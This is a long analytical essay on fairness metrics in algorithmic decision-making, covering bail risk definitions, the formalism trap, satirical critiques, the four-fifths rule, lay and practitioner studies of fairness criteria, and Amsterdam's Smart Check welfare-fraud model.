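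According to EU Reporter's *Gender equality* (2025), women made up 34% of board members at the EU's largest listed companies, and countries with national quotas had the highest shares. The imbalance was more than twice as severe in countries that had taken no substantial action as in those that had. Some of this difference may have existed before the quotas, since countries with more women in senior jobs may find it easier to pass such laws. The comparison was also made while the quotas were in force, so it does not show whether the balance would last without them.

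The EU directive's targets for women on company boards, 40% of non-executive seats or 33% of all director positions, were due by 30 June 2026. Shortly before then, only 18 of the 27 member states had passed the necessary rules, according to Melis, in *Women at the top, two thirds of countries in compliance*. Poland Insight's *Polish Companies Must Close Gender Gap in Boardrooms by June* reports that women held 19.9% of the relevant seats in Poland at the end of 2025. Austria raised its quota for the supervisory boards of listed companies from 30% to 40% on the day of the deadline. Women held an average of 31.7% of those seats, according to Martinek (2026), in *Wie Frauen mehr Kontrolle übernehmen sollen*. This average was close to the old quota, which suggests that many Austrian companies were appointing few more women than the law required and that the balance still depended on the rule.

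The directive expires at the end of 2038, and Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *Adoption of the Women on Boards Directive* notes that the Commission must first assess whether to extend it. Women's share of seats alone will not show whether that share can last without the directive. Malta's Human Rights Directorate's *Women on Boards EU Directive* describes a selection process in which companies compare candidates' qualifications against clear criteria. Records of those comparisons could provide better evidence by showing how often a woman got the post only because the rules favoured her over an equally qualified man. If that became rare while the share of women held steady, the quota would be close to redundant. Thinking about stable states would lead someone to ask for this measurement, which they might overlook if they watched only the 40% figure.

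### Formalisation and the meaning of risk

Formal work can also affect ethical debate before anyone runs a model. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways computing can support social reform, including as a "formalizer". Officials often work with broad standards, such as acting in "the best interests of the child". Such wording lets them respond to unusual cases and helps legislators who disagree to pass a law, but it also leaves important choices to people whose reasoning nobody checks. A programmer cannot leave the standard that vague, because somebody has to specify which outcome the software should predict, which information it may use and what score counts as high.

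Abebe and colleagues argue that formal models give the public something to contest. Their main example is bail. At an American bail hearing, the legally relevant risk is that the defendant will flee the jurisdiction or violently harm somebody before trial. Many risk assessment tools instead predict whether the defendant will miss a court date. People miss hearings for ordinary reasons, such as having no transport or misunderstanding when and where to appear. A tool that treats all missed hearings as the same risk exaggerates the danger these people pose.

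The definition can reverse the order in which a judge sees two defendants, as these invented figures show.

| | Defendant 1 | Defendant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a hearing for any reason | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of fleeing or violently harming someone | 2% | 8% |

A tool that predicts missed hearings ranks the first defendant as the greater risk, although a text message and a bus fare might be enough to get that person to court. A tool that predicts what the law is concerned with ranks the second defendant higher. Auditing the first tool with a fairness metric might not reveal the mistake, because its false positive rates for missed hearings could be equal across racial groups while it stigmatised harmless people in all of them.

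A judge may use "risk" without ever saying which danger the word refers to, and lawyers could object to that without any software. But the developers of a tool must choose an outcome from the records, and once they disclose that choice, a defence lawyer can compare it with the law. The formula then changes the debate by exposing an ambiguity, while the argument against the tool rests on a legal standard that existed before the tool did. This better meets Peterson and Spahn's demand for a justification than a gradual change in people's intuitions would.

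Formalisation can also reveal that people who agree on a policy want different things. Abebe and colleagues describe work on subsidies for households that a sudden loss of income could push into serious financial trouble. An agency might want to minimise the expected number of households that get into trouble, or to protect the household most likely to do so. Suppose it has one subsidy, which would lower the first household's risk from 80% to 70% or the second's from 40% to 10%. Helping the second household prevents more trouble on average, but helping the first protects the household at greatest risk. In some cases, the two objectives rank households in exactly the opposite order. Officials who had agreed to "help struggling families" would have to decide which objective they meant.

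Mathematics can also narrow what people may reasonably demand. Abebe and colleagues call this role "rebuttal", and their examples include the impossibility results for risk scores. Someone who insists that a court use risk scores that are calibrated and have equal error rates may have to give up one demand after learning that the court cannot always satisfy both. The theorem gives that person a reason to rank the two demands, although it does not show which matters more.

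Formalisation does not guarantee a public debate. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that developers may make the choices privately, and that they often use whatever data are easy to obtain. Courts, for example, routinely record missed hearings, but finding out why each person missed one takes extra work. Formalisation can also do harm, for example by drawing attention away from values that are hard to quantify. Attempts to define risk have led some critics of bail tools to reject the tools altogether, because they think any definition the available data permit would have serious flaws. Other activists want courts to collect new evidence, such as how much support a defendant has in the community. Both responses are more likely to influence a court if it publishes the proposed definition of risk before it buys the software, while it can still change the definition or decide not to buy.

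## The argument that metrics crowd out ethical questions

Every measure leaves something out, but critics argue that fairness metrics also take up the attention and authority that the omitted questions need, so those questions are never discussed. For example, if a court publishes its definition of risk, people may argue only about the definition and never ask whether the court should jail people based on a prediction at all.

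### The formalism trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five mistakes that computer scientists make when they treat fairness as a property of software. One is the formalism trap, the belief that a mathematical definition can capture what fairness means. They think such a definition loses three features of the concept.

Fairness is procedural, in that the reason for a decision matters as well as its outcome. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, although she loses her job either way. A formula that compares outcomes gives the same result in both cases. Fairness is also contextual, because only a society's history explains which distinctions are wrongful. Putting people with surnames from A to M at the front of a queue is arbitrary, but putting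 white people at the front is degrading, even if everyone else waits equally long under both rules.

Finally, fairness is contestable. Legislators, courts and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination, and Selbst and colleagues think a liberal society depends on their ability to do so. A programmer who writes one definition into software takes a side in that debate, usually without any public process. When American agencies reversed their position on disparate impact in 2026, a vendor that had built the old guidance into its product had to decide whether to keep the old view of discrimination or adopt the new one.

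Selbst and colleagues add that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants in each of two groups, and so passes an audit that compares those rates. If the judge overrides half of those flags in one group and a tenth in the other, the court detains 10% of the harmless defendants in the first group and 18% in the second.

Metrics could crowd out ethical questions most directly at sentencing. Judges punish for at least seven recognised reasons, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score quantifies only one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and judges may give that reason more weight because it comes with a number. Selbst and colleagues suggest this could happen but do not measure whether it does.

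These critics would keep using mathematics, but they ask whose problem a formula solves. They warn of "rhetorical closure", in which a group declares a problem solved after redefining it to fit a solution it already has. Their procedural objection is strongest against metrics that compare rates. Counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a different race would have changed the decision, comes closer to the question a court would ask about the dismissed woman, but it would not show whether anyone had listened to her side.

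### The mulching proposal

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the case through satire. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, grinds elderly people into a nutritious slurry to relieve food shortages and population ageing. An algorithm finds people who look over 60 and have few social ties, and drones collect them. The narrators are researchers who offer to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

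The engineers test the system on 900 photographs and find that it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 11.2% of African-American cisgender women and 1.1% of white non-binary people. They add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. The rates for all thirty groups then lie between 41% and 57%, which the narrators consider far fairer.

No group is safer, because the rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6% and every other group's rate has risen. The simple average across the groups has gone from 9% to about 50%, an extreme case of levelling down. For accountability, victims get ten seconds to object, and bereaved relatives who win an appeal are offered another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the victim's scores.

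Near the end, the narrators imagine a critic who says they treated every fault as a problem of implementation and ignored "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". The satire shows that a system can pass these checks and still be monstrous. It cannot show how often real auditors overlook what a system is for, and few researchers would say that equal rates could justify killing.

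*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes a judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts of the case. The refusal rates and error rates are identical for all groups. Each prisoner still has a complaint, because each had a right to proper consideration regardless of how the judge treated anyone else. Philosophers call this a non-comparative injustice, and a metric that compares groups will not detect it.

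### Green on pretrial detention

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) attributes such failures to analysis that is too narrow. Formal algorithmic fairness, as he calls it, resembles formal equality of opportunity and covers only the inputs and outputs of a single decision point. In his substantive approach, analysts start from social hierarchies, in which dominant groups treat others as inferior and hold more of the resources, and consider whether an algorithm could help reduce them. Green does not offer a metric for this because he thinks a formula would distort substantive equality.

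Green's main example is pretrial detention. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, so the impossibility results would not apply. But if defendants reoffended at the rates recorded in Broward County, judges who detained everyone the tool flagged would jail 51 of every 100 black defendants and 39 of every 100 white ones. Green argues that this would punish black communities for conditions that discrimination created, while appearing fair. Detention also makes defendants more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later.

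He therefore regards the impossibility results as a symptom of two harms. Oppression has left one group with a higher rate of the outcome before the decision is made, and the court then punishes people for being likely to have that outcome. The results seem to limit what reformers can achieve only if they analyze the decision alone and take both harms as given.

Green's alternative has three steps. Reformers first establish whether these harms are present. If neither is, Green accepts the ordinary metrics, but in pretrial detention he finds both. The second step is to look for reforms that address the harms. A "relational" reform narrows the gap in risk itself, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which have reduced crime in studies he cites. A "structural" reform makes the decision less consequential. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention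 for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. Others offer support to high-risk defendants. Reformers consider whether algorithms could help only in the third step, perhaps by clearing old criminal records automatically or by directing support to defendants who need it.

Structural reform reduces the number of people affected by the choice between metrics, but it does not let the court escape that choice. Suppose the tool described earlier is used on two groups of 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and resulting false positive rates of 20% and 5%. It wrongly flags 100 people in the first group and 40 in the second. If the court rules out detention for four fifths of defendants and both sets of rates stay the same among the rest, it wrongly detains 20 and 8. The gap shrinks from 60 people to 12, but the false positive rates are as unequal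 as before, and the judge still has to choose between the metrics for the remaining defendants. Offering support also leaves a milder form of the choice whenever there are too few places, because somebody must decide whose missed needs matter most.

Relational reform can remove the mathematical conflict by equalising the base rates, but reforms such as better schools take too long to help a defendant whose hearing is tomorrow. Green's argument is most persuasive as advice to legislators, who can change what happens to a person with a high score when a judge usually cannot.

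### Who should repair the gap

Fazelpour and Lipton trace the problem to what political philosophers call ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just world and judges the real world by how far it falls short. A non-ideal theorist starts from an actual injustice and asks what causes it and who ought to act. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most research on fairness metrics is ideal theory on a small scale. The researcher imagines a world in which groups fare equally, measures how far a model falls short of it, and adjusts the model to narrow the gap.

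The distance from demographic parity contains no information about its causes. East Asian students are over-represented in American higher education compared with white students despite past discrimination, while black students are under-represented because of it. Both gaps violate demographic parity, so a university that tried to close every gap would treat them as the same problem.

Closing a gap between groups can also hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Lipton and colleagues studied software that had to equalise admission rates for men and women without using sex as an input. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, it favoured applicants to subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to those dominated by men, such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women who applied in machine learning, where the programme most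 lacked women.

The size of a gap also does not determine who should repair it. Suppose that 80 men and 20 women, all equally qualified, apply for ten jobs at an engineering firm. Equal hiring rates produce eight men and two women, which is 30 percentage points short of an even split. Schools, the university and the firm's advertising may each have contributed to this gap. If the firm closes the whole gap by hiring five women, a woman's chance of a job is 25% and a man's is about 6%. People who agree on the size of the gap could still disagree about this remedy. Some would call it fair because of past exclusion, and others would say that the schools should have acted and that these men are losing out because the schools did not.

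Fazelpour and Lipton offer no theory for settling who is responsible, and say that this will take human judgement for the foreseeable future. But they have found a gap in the statement of goals that Schwöbel and Remmers recommend. Besides saying who is at a disadvantage and why, a decision-maker should explain why it is responsible for correcting the disadvantage. A bank that once refused loans to a neighbourhood has an obligation to the people there that a new lender does not have, though the new lender may have other reasons to help.

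### How the four-fifths rule became a target

A ratio of selection rates below 80%, which breaches the American four-fifths rule, is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the full procedure. The person suing must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. An employer that succeeds in this defence still loses if it has refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

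Computer scientists turned the first step of the disparate impact doctrine into a formula and gave it the name of the whole doctrine. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise this substitution and describe how developers then built the formula into popular fairness software. A user can now pass a test with a legal-sounding name even if nobody has considered whether the selection criteria relate to the job.

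Employers changed their behaviour too. Abebe and colleagues cite the rule as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Regulators meant the rule as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination, but some practitioners enforce it strictly and neglect other kinds of bias. An employer could reach 80% without treating anyone better.

| What the employer does | Hired from group 1 | Hired from group 2 | Ratio of rates |
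|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% |
| Drops a needless requirement that kept out group 2 | 60 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 80% |
| Rejects ten more people from group 1 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80% |
| Attracts 20 hopeless applicants from group 1 | 60 of 120 | 40 of 100 | 80% |

Only the employer that drops the requirement has removed a barrier. A fixed threshold is also a poor guide to how serious a gap is, as Ferrara argues. An employer that hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another fails, because the second group's hiring rate is 60% of the first's, though the difference is two people and may be due to chance. An employer that hires 25,000 of 50,000 applicants from one group and 20,500 of 50,000 from another passes at 82%, though the difference is 4,500 people.

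The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to how the federal guidelines containing the rule affect employers, but its remedy is the opposite of what Selbst and colleagues would want. Selbst and colleagues criticise people who stop at the 80% threshold and forget the rest of the procedure, whereas the Office's opinion weakens the rest by presuming that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, but few employers would have to answer that question under the opinion's presumption.

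The rule may soon lose its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. National Law Review notes that the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 in its agenda. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

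This change in policy is a partial test of the crowding-out argument. If the four-fifths number was displacing better questions, employers should return to those questions as they stop using it. Early legal advice suggests otherwise. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* predicts that employers with compliance systems built around four-fifths calculations may be tempted to cut back those systems, along with their studies of whether tests are valid and their reviews of alternatives. That is a law firm's forecast, and the policy change also weakened the incentive for all three. Still, it suggests that the crude number may have been one reason employers asked the other questions at all.

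### Whether stating goals first is enough

Schwöbel and Remmers agree with much of this criticism. The goals they ask for restore the context that a formula lacks, and people can contest a goal once the decision-maker has published it. But Logan-Nolan Industries also had clear goals before anyone audited its algorithm, which were to feed people and to relieve an ageing society.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the satire, comes closer to the proposal. In it, a company lets every client choose its values first, either by picking a template such as "Dignity-First Mulching" or by uploading a sacred text. The company then compares the share of each group that it kills with the share the community prefers, and celebrates errors of four percentage points or less. The only value it does not want to serve is opposition to mulching. The paper is a satire of pluralistic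 alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the values of many different communities. Asking decision-makers to state their goals carries the same danger if the main decision has already been made.

Schwöbel and Remmers could reply that an ethical goal must identify who will be better off, and that an honest modeller would include deaths among the effects. That would rule out mulching elderly people, but only because the modeller thinks their lives count, a judgement that does not come from stating the goal before choosing a metric. A decision-maker would do better to publish, alongside its goal, a list of things it will not do to anyone whatever the benefit, such as jailing a person without a hearing.

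Another risk is that decision-makers will consider only goals they can compute. A team that has to deliver a model may quietly replace "defendants should be treated with respect" with something it has data on. Selbst and colleagues warn that people who start with the technology never get to ask whether they should build it.

The procedure does not make this outcome inevitable. The company boards example involves no algorithm, and in discussing it Schwöbel and Remmers moved away from a formula towards helping women compete. They were free to reach that conclusion, but a court that has already paid for risk software has a reason to avoid it. One safeguard is to compare the model with at least one alternative that pursues the same goal without making predictions about individuals. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing. Detaining the 100 with the highest scores might prevent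 40 missed hearings and jail 60 people who would have turned up. Sending text reminders to everyone might prevent 30 and jail nobody. Both results are easy to compute, but the court will compare them only if somebody proposes the reminders before it buys the software.

### Keeping a metric as a diagnostic

Fazelpour and Lipton accept that many metrics are useful diagnostics, but they object when researchers call them definitions of fairness, because companies can then use them as certificates of fairness. The hiring platform Pymetrics, for instance, relied on demographic parity alone when it described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) similarly warns that software with pass-or-fail reports can create false confidence. It proposes "Key Ethics Indicators" for assessing an algorithm more broadly against the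 decision-maker's own values in the particular case.

A metric used as a diagnostic can raise the ethical questions that critics expect metrics to crowd out. Abebe and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial facial analysis systems performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM responded by reporting better accuracy. But the error rates also helped start a debate about whether anyone should use the technology, and further research and advocacy led governments to question, limit or ban facial recognition in some settings.

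Newer diagnostics also examine procedure. Ferrara points out that a model can select two groups at equal rates while favouring one of them on some features and penalising it on others. In his thesis, he tests for this by calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to guess people's groups from those contributions. If the guesses are better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. This partly answers the charge that formulas capture only outcomes. But a hiring model that rewards engineering degrees would probably fail the test wherever more men have them, so someone still has to judge whether the degree is a good reason to select someone.

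Kernahan, Doorn and colleagues defend abstraction more generally. An organisation that wants to hire fairly has to break that aim into smaller parts, including a fair algorithm, a legal basis and a way for applicants to challenge decisions. They think abstraction goes wrong when it drops context that matters, and on this view a metric is harmless as long as the organisation also deals with the other parts.

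The four-fifths rule began as a diagnostic, so calling a metric a diagnostic is not enough to keep it one. If employers face no further inquiry once they reach a ratio of 80%, they will aim for 80%. Abolishing thresholds would avoid this, but a regulator with a small staff needs some way to decide whom to investigate. It could open an inquiry when the ratio falls below the threshold, without treating a higher ratio as a reason to close one. An employer at 79% would have to show immediately that its requirements measure ability to do the job, and one at 81% would have to show this if a rejected applicant gave a good reason to ask.

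## What people and developers do when asked what is fair

A job applicant can think an employer's requirements are unfair without ever having heard of equalised odds. Researchers have often asked people without technical training to choose a fairness metric from a short list, or have inferred their preference from their choices between models, as Srivastava and colleagues did in 2019. The answers varied with the setting. In a review of this work, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) report that people in one study of bail wanted equal false positive rates, while people in a study of child maltreatment predictions wanted equal true positive rates as well. But people who have to choose from a list may pick the metric closest to what they mean, even if none matches it.

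### 47 criteria from 18 people

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 adults with no AI training write their own fairness criteria for a model that gives loan applicants a good or bad credit rating. The model used 20 features from a German data set, including savings, age, gender, whether the applicant was a foreign worker and whether they had a registered telephone.

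In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. A researcher then showed them cards explaining eight existing metrics, six for groups and two for individuals. Next, they turned their ideas into criteria, using software that let them choose features, define groups, build formulas and set the most unfairness they would accept. If participants could not express an idea in the software, a researcher helped structure it and wrote the code on the spot. Participants then saw how the model scored.

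| Type of criterion | Number | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing metric as it stood | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers and people in other jobs |
| Existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | Demographic parity for women and men, and the same rating for anyone whose gender is switched |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 | The share of good borrowers who get a bad rating |
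| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 | No use of gender, foreign worker status or telephone in training |

The new outcome metrics were mostly close to old ones. Three compared groups under extra conditions. In the table's example, the other three were the overall false negative rate, which statisticians have long used and which does not compare groups. If 90 men and 10 women would repay, and the model gives bad ratings to five of these women and none of the men, the rate is only 5%, although half of these women were wrongly given bad ratings.

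Participants were more original about whom to protect. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric unchanged, only 2 concerned a legally protected attribute. Others covered groups such as people in unskilled jobs, and some participants wanted to protect applicants with more than two dependants.

### From a worry about women to a formula

Participant P6, a 26-year-old woman who worked in education, worried about "a built-in bias against women" because of how society had treated them in the past. She was willing to give the model an applicant's gender, but thought two otherwise identical people should get the same prediction.

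She turned this into a criterion with two conditions, both of which the model had to meet. If X stands for an applicant's other features and p for the model's prediction, they are:

p(X, female) = p(X, male), for each applicant

P(good rating | female) = P(good rating | male)

The first condition is almost a word-for-word translation of her remark about identical people. Luo and colleagues call it counterfactual fairness, but it is simpler than Kusner and colleagues' metric of the same name because it changes only the gender entry. It doesn't require working out how being a woman might have affected an applicant's savings or job, and any model that doesn't use gender satisfies it.

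The second condition, demographic parity, seems to come from her worry about history. Unlike the first condition, it could reveal a gap that arose because past discrimination left women with less money.

The two conditions can conflict. Suppose the model gives a good rating to anyone with enough savings, and 70 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women have enough. It meets the first condition but misses the second by ten percentage points. Lowering the savings requirement for women would close the gap but break the first condition, because some women would get a good rating that they would not get if they were recorded as men. The bank could look for other features that predict repayment and produce equal rates, though the model might then be less accurate. P6 might welcome that, or she might decide that one condition matters more to her. Luo and colleagues do not report asking her about such a case.

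Another participant's criterion shows a smaller way a translation can go wrong. P7 wanted foreign workers who were bad credit risks to have the same chance of a good rating as other bad risks, among people seeking short loans. The paper describes these as loans of up to one year, but its formula includes loans of up to 24 months. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but a participant checking a formula has to notice a wrong number, which is harder than agreeing with a sentence. The formula also doesn't show whether P7 saw an undeserved good rating as a favour or as a danger to a borrower who might default.

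### How far the design shaped the answers

The study covered only credit and had only 18 participants, recruited through a university's public postings and social media. Eleven of them had master's degrees. The results show that people without AI training can produce such criteria with help, but not how common each view is among borrowers.

The metric cards are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how well existing metrics fit people's ideas. Every participant saw the cards before writing any formulas, and 23 of the 29 outcome criteria used or combined metrics from them. The researchers presented the cards as illustrations, and feedback from a pilot suggested that they did not influence the criteria. But a proper test would have included a second group who wrote their criteria before seeing the cards.

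Help from researchers could have had a similar effect, since someone who structures a vague idea may also add to its content. Participants did review and confirm the results, and they scored an average of 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts. The score suggests that they understood the material, but the quiz did not test whether each formula matched what the participant had said.

Rules about features were especially hard to score. The software calculated the percentage of a participant's rules that the model followed, so if a participant had ten rules and the model broke only the one against using gender, it would score 90%. With a tolerance of 15%, the model would count as fair, even if gender was the participant's main concern.

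### When people want features left out

Ten of the 18 rules about features banned certain features from training. The others were more elaborate. One participant wanted credit history to matter most, savings to count as well, and gender and age to have no weight.

Proxies can make a ban ineffective, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found with job applications stripped of names and pronouns. Luo and colleagues did not test whether learning this would change participants' minds.

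*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) reports an experiment in which many people said they preferred algorithms that cannot see protected characteristics, but stopped insisting on this when it would disadvantage marginalised groups. Most of these people apparently valued blindness for its results. The shift was about as large among computer scientists and lawyers as among the general public.

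However, some objections to a feature do not depend on results. A participant who asks why a bank needs to know whether someone has a telephone is questioning the bank's reasons, and evidence about proxies would not address that objection. They could keep the ban on the feature and add an outcome metric to detect unfair outcomes that the ban does not prevent. Eight of the 18 participants had already written criteria of both kinds.

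### Different metrics for different features

A companion study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), used the same credit data but gave participants a more structured task. They were asked to choose the features that mattered for fairness, pair each with a metric and set a tolerance, and they could also describe a metric of their own. The researchers recruited 30 people but excluded four who judged fairness by whether the model relied on features that show ability to repay, so the results describe the 26 who already thought of fairness in terms of outcomes.

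The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of features and metrics. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a metric of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is one of the metrics experts use most. It may have seemed too crude on its own, since participants often wanted to compare people who were alike in other ways. One thought a bank should check the salary or savings of an applicant with many dependants before comparing that person with anyone else.

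Twenty participants used different metrics for different features. One of them wanted similar applicants to get similar results regardless of credit history, but chose equal opportunity for foreign workers. For gender, they wanted equal approval rates for men and women who were alike in some legitimate respect, such as the amount they wanted to borrow. An auditor who applied one metric to every feature would have misrepresented this person's view.

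Between them, participants chose all but one of the 26 protected and unprotected features. Gender and foreign worker status were the most popular, with 21 participants each, but 15 chose telephone and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. Some thought a bank should not prejudge what people want to buy.

Participants were also strict, with most tolerances below 6%. For comparison, the study cites a common development standard of 10% and the 20% shortfall that the four-fifths rule allows. These figures are only roughly comparable. A 5% tolerance for counterfactual fairness could mean that one applicant in 20 would get a different rating if their gender were changed, whereas for equal opportunity it means a gap of five percentage points between groups.

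The test set of 200 applicants was also too small to check whether groups met such strict standards. If 60 applicants were women, 140 were men and about 70% of each group got good ratings, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' rates would be about 14 percentage points.

Participants could also see the model's results while choosing metrics and tolerances. They had nothing to gain from a particular verdict, but a lender that copied this procedure could do the fairness hacking described earlier. The study with 18 people avoided this by showing the results last.

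### Disagreement about who is disadvantaged

Choosing a metric for each feature does not settle which people deserve extra help. Lima and colleagues studied this in two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that treated everyone equally, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged groups, or about one with no information about whom it favoured.

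People of all political views and backgrounds approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged, but they split over favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, members of racial minorities approved of it and members of the dominant racial group did not.

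Some participants first read that decisions in the field had long been unjust to some groups, but this made no difference to their views of the algorithm that favoured those groups. Lima and colleagues trace the split in opinion partly to disagreement about who, if anyone, is marginalised. The descriptions deliberately named no groups, so participants had to decide for themselves which groups were meant.

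Similarly, readers may approve of a bank's published goal of helping "historically disadvantaged customers" while thinking of different people. The bank would have to specify the groups to write a formula, but the experiments suggest that naming them and describing their history will not persuade everyone that they should get priority.

### What developers do

Developers often start with a much less developed idea of fairness than P6 did. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness in terms of data, such as having balanced records. Some initially confused it with accuracy, including one who considered a Covid-19 model fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

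At most three of the 26 practitioners used explicit fairness metrics. In the paper's main results, three used them, 12 did little or no evaluation and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. A separate summary table gives these counts as 2, 8 and 16, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The low number partly reflects the sample. Several practitioners worked on subjects such as wireless communication or remote sensing, where a model may not make decisions about people. Most belonged to teams of 4 to 12, and a large bank with a compliance department might do more. But interviewees had a reason to exaggerate their efforts, because fairness sounds good, and the interviewers explained the concept to people who did not know it.

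Knowing the metrics did not guarantee that fairness affected decisions. One data science manager had used demographic parity, equalised odds and several other metrics, but said the team would give fairness a low priority unless it was an explicit product requirement. Sixteen of the 26 practitioners left fairness out when making trade-offs between performance, usability and deadlines. A software developer said there had been no trade-off because there was no fairness requirement.

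Even with a written requirement, developers may not know what to measure. Boufaied and colleagues quote an example from other research, that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Taken literally, this might even stop a bank from considering whether applicants can repay. One practitioner described a more useful requirement, that a model should predict traffic levels consistently across all types of road. A developer can test this by choosing a measure of error and comparing it across road types.

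### How much of a goal existing metrics can carry

In both credit studies, existing metrics covered most of what people wanted to check about outcomes. They covered 23 of the 29 outcome criteria in the study with 18 people, counting combinations of metrics, and 100 of the 128 pairs in the companion study. Many of the metrics participants described themselves also combined existing ones. A bank that consulted its customers would therefore often find usable formulas, although it might need several and would have to rank them when they conflicted.

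The proportion is much lower once rules about features are included. Of the 47 criteria, 15, about a third, used an existing metric unchanged, and 18 concerned how the model reached its decisions. Software can check whether a model uses gender, but a standard metric that compares outcomes would not show whether the bank had a good reason to ask about someone's telephone.

Even a third may overstate how often existing metrics capture the kind of ethical goal that Schwöbel and Remmers have in mind. The researchers asked people how to judge a model's current decisions, not what should improve for whom over the next ten years. Participants also couldn't use the software to express a family's later debts or credit record. Someone who wanted lasting access to credit for a neighbourhood could have chosen equal approval rates as the closest available option, and the researchers would have counted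 this as a successful use of an existing metric.

A bank could find out how much a formula leaves out by showing the people who proposed it cases where it might not match what they said. For example, it could show P6 the model that relies on savings, explain why the two rates differ, and ask whether she still thinks the model is unfair. If she objects only to the ten-point gap, demographic parity expresses her concern well. If she would accept the gap as long as the bank helped women build up savings, the bank has learned part of her goal that her formula left out.

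## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, a fairness metric chosen on ethical grounds

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city consulted representatives of benefit recipients and chose a fairness metric by considering how needless investigations affect people. This comes close to the order Schwöbel and Remmers recommend, although the project began three years before their paper.

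Independent evaluations of public-sector systems are still scarce, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. Amsterdam gave journalists its code and documents on request, and their analysis appears in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals. The staff could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results, so small differences between groups are uncertain.

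### What the city wanted

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit them at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and payments may be late in the meantime. Officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

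Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Sex and nationality were not among them. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) explains that the model scored each feature and added up the scores, so staff could see how much each one contributed. Applications with a total score above 0.56 went to the investigators. According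 to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee then confirmed that the application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

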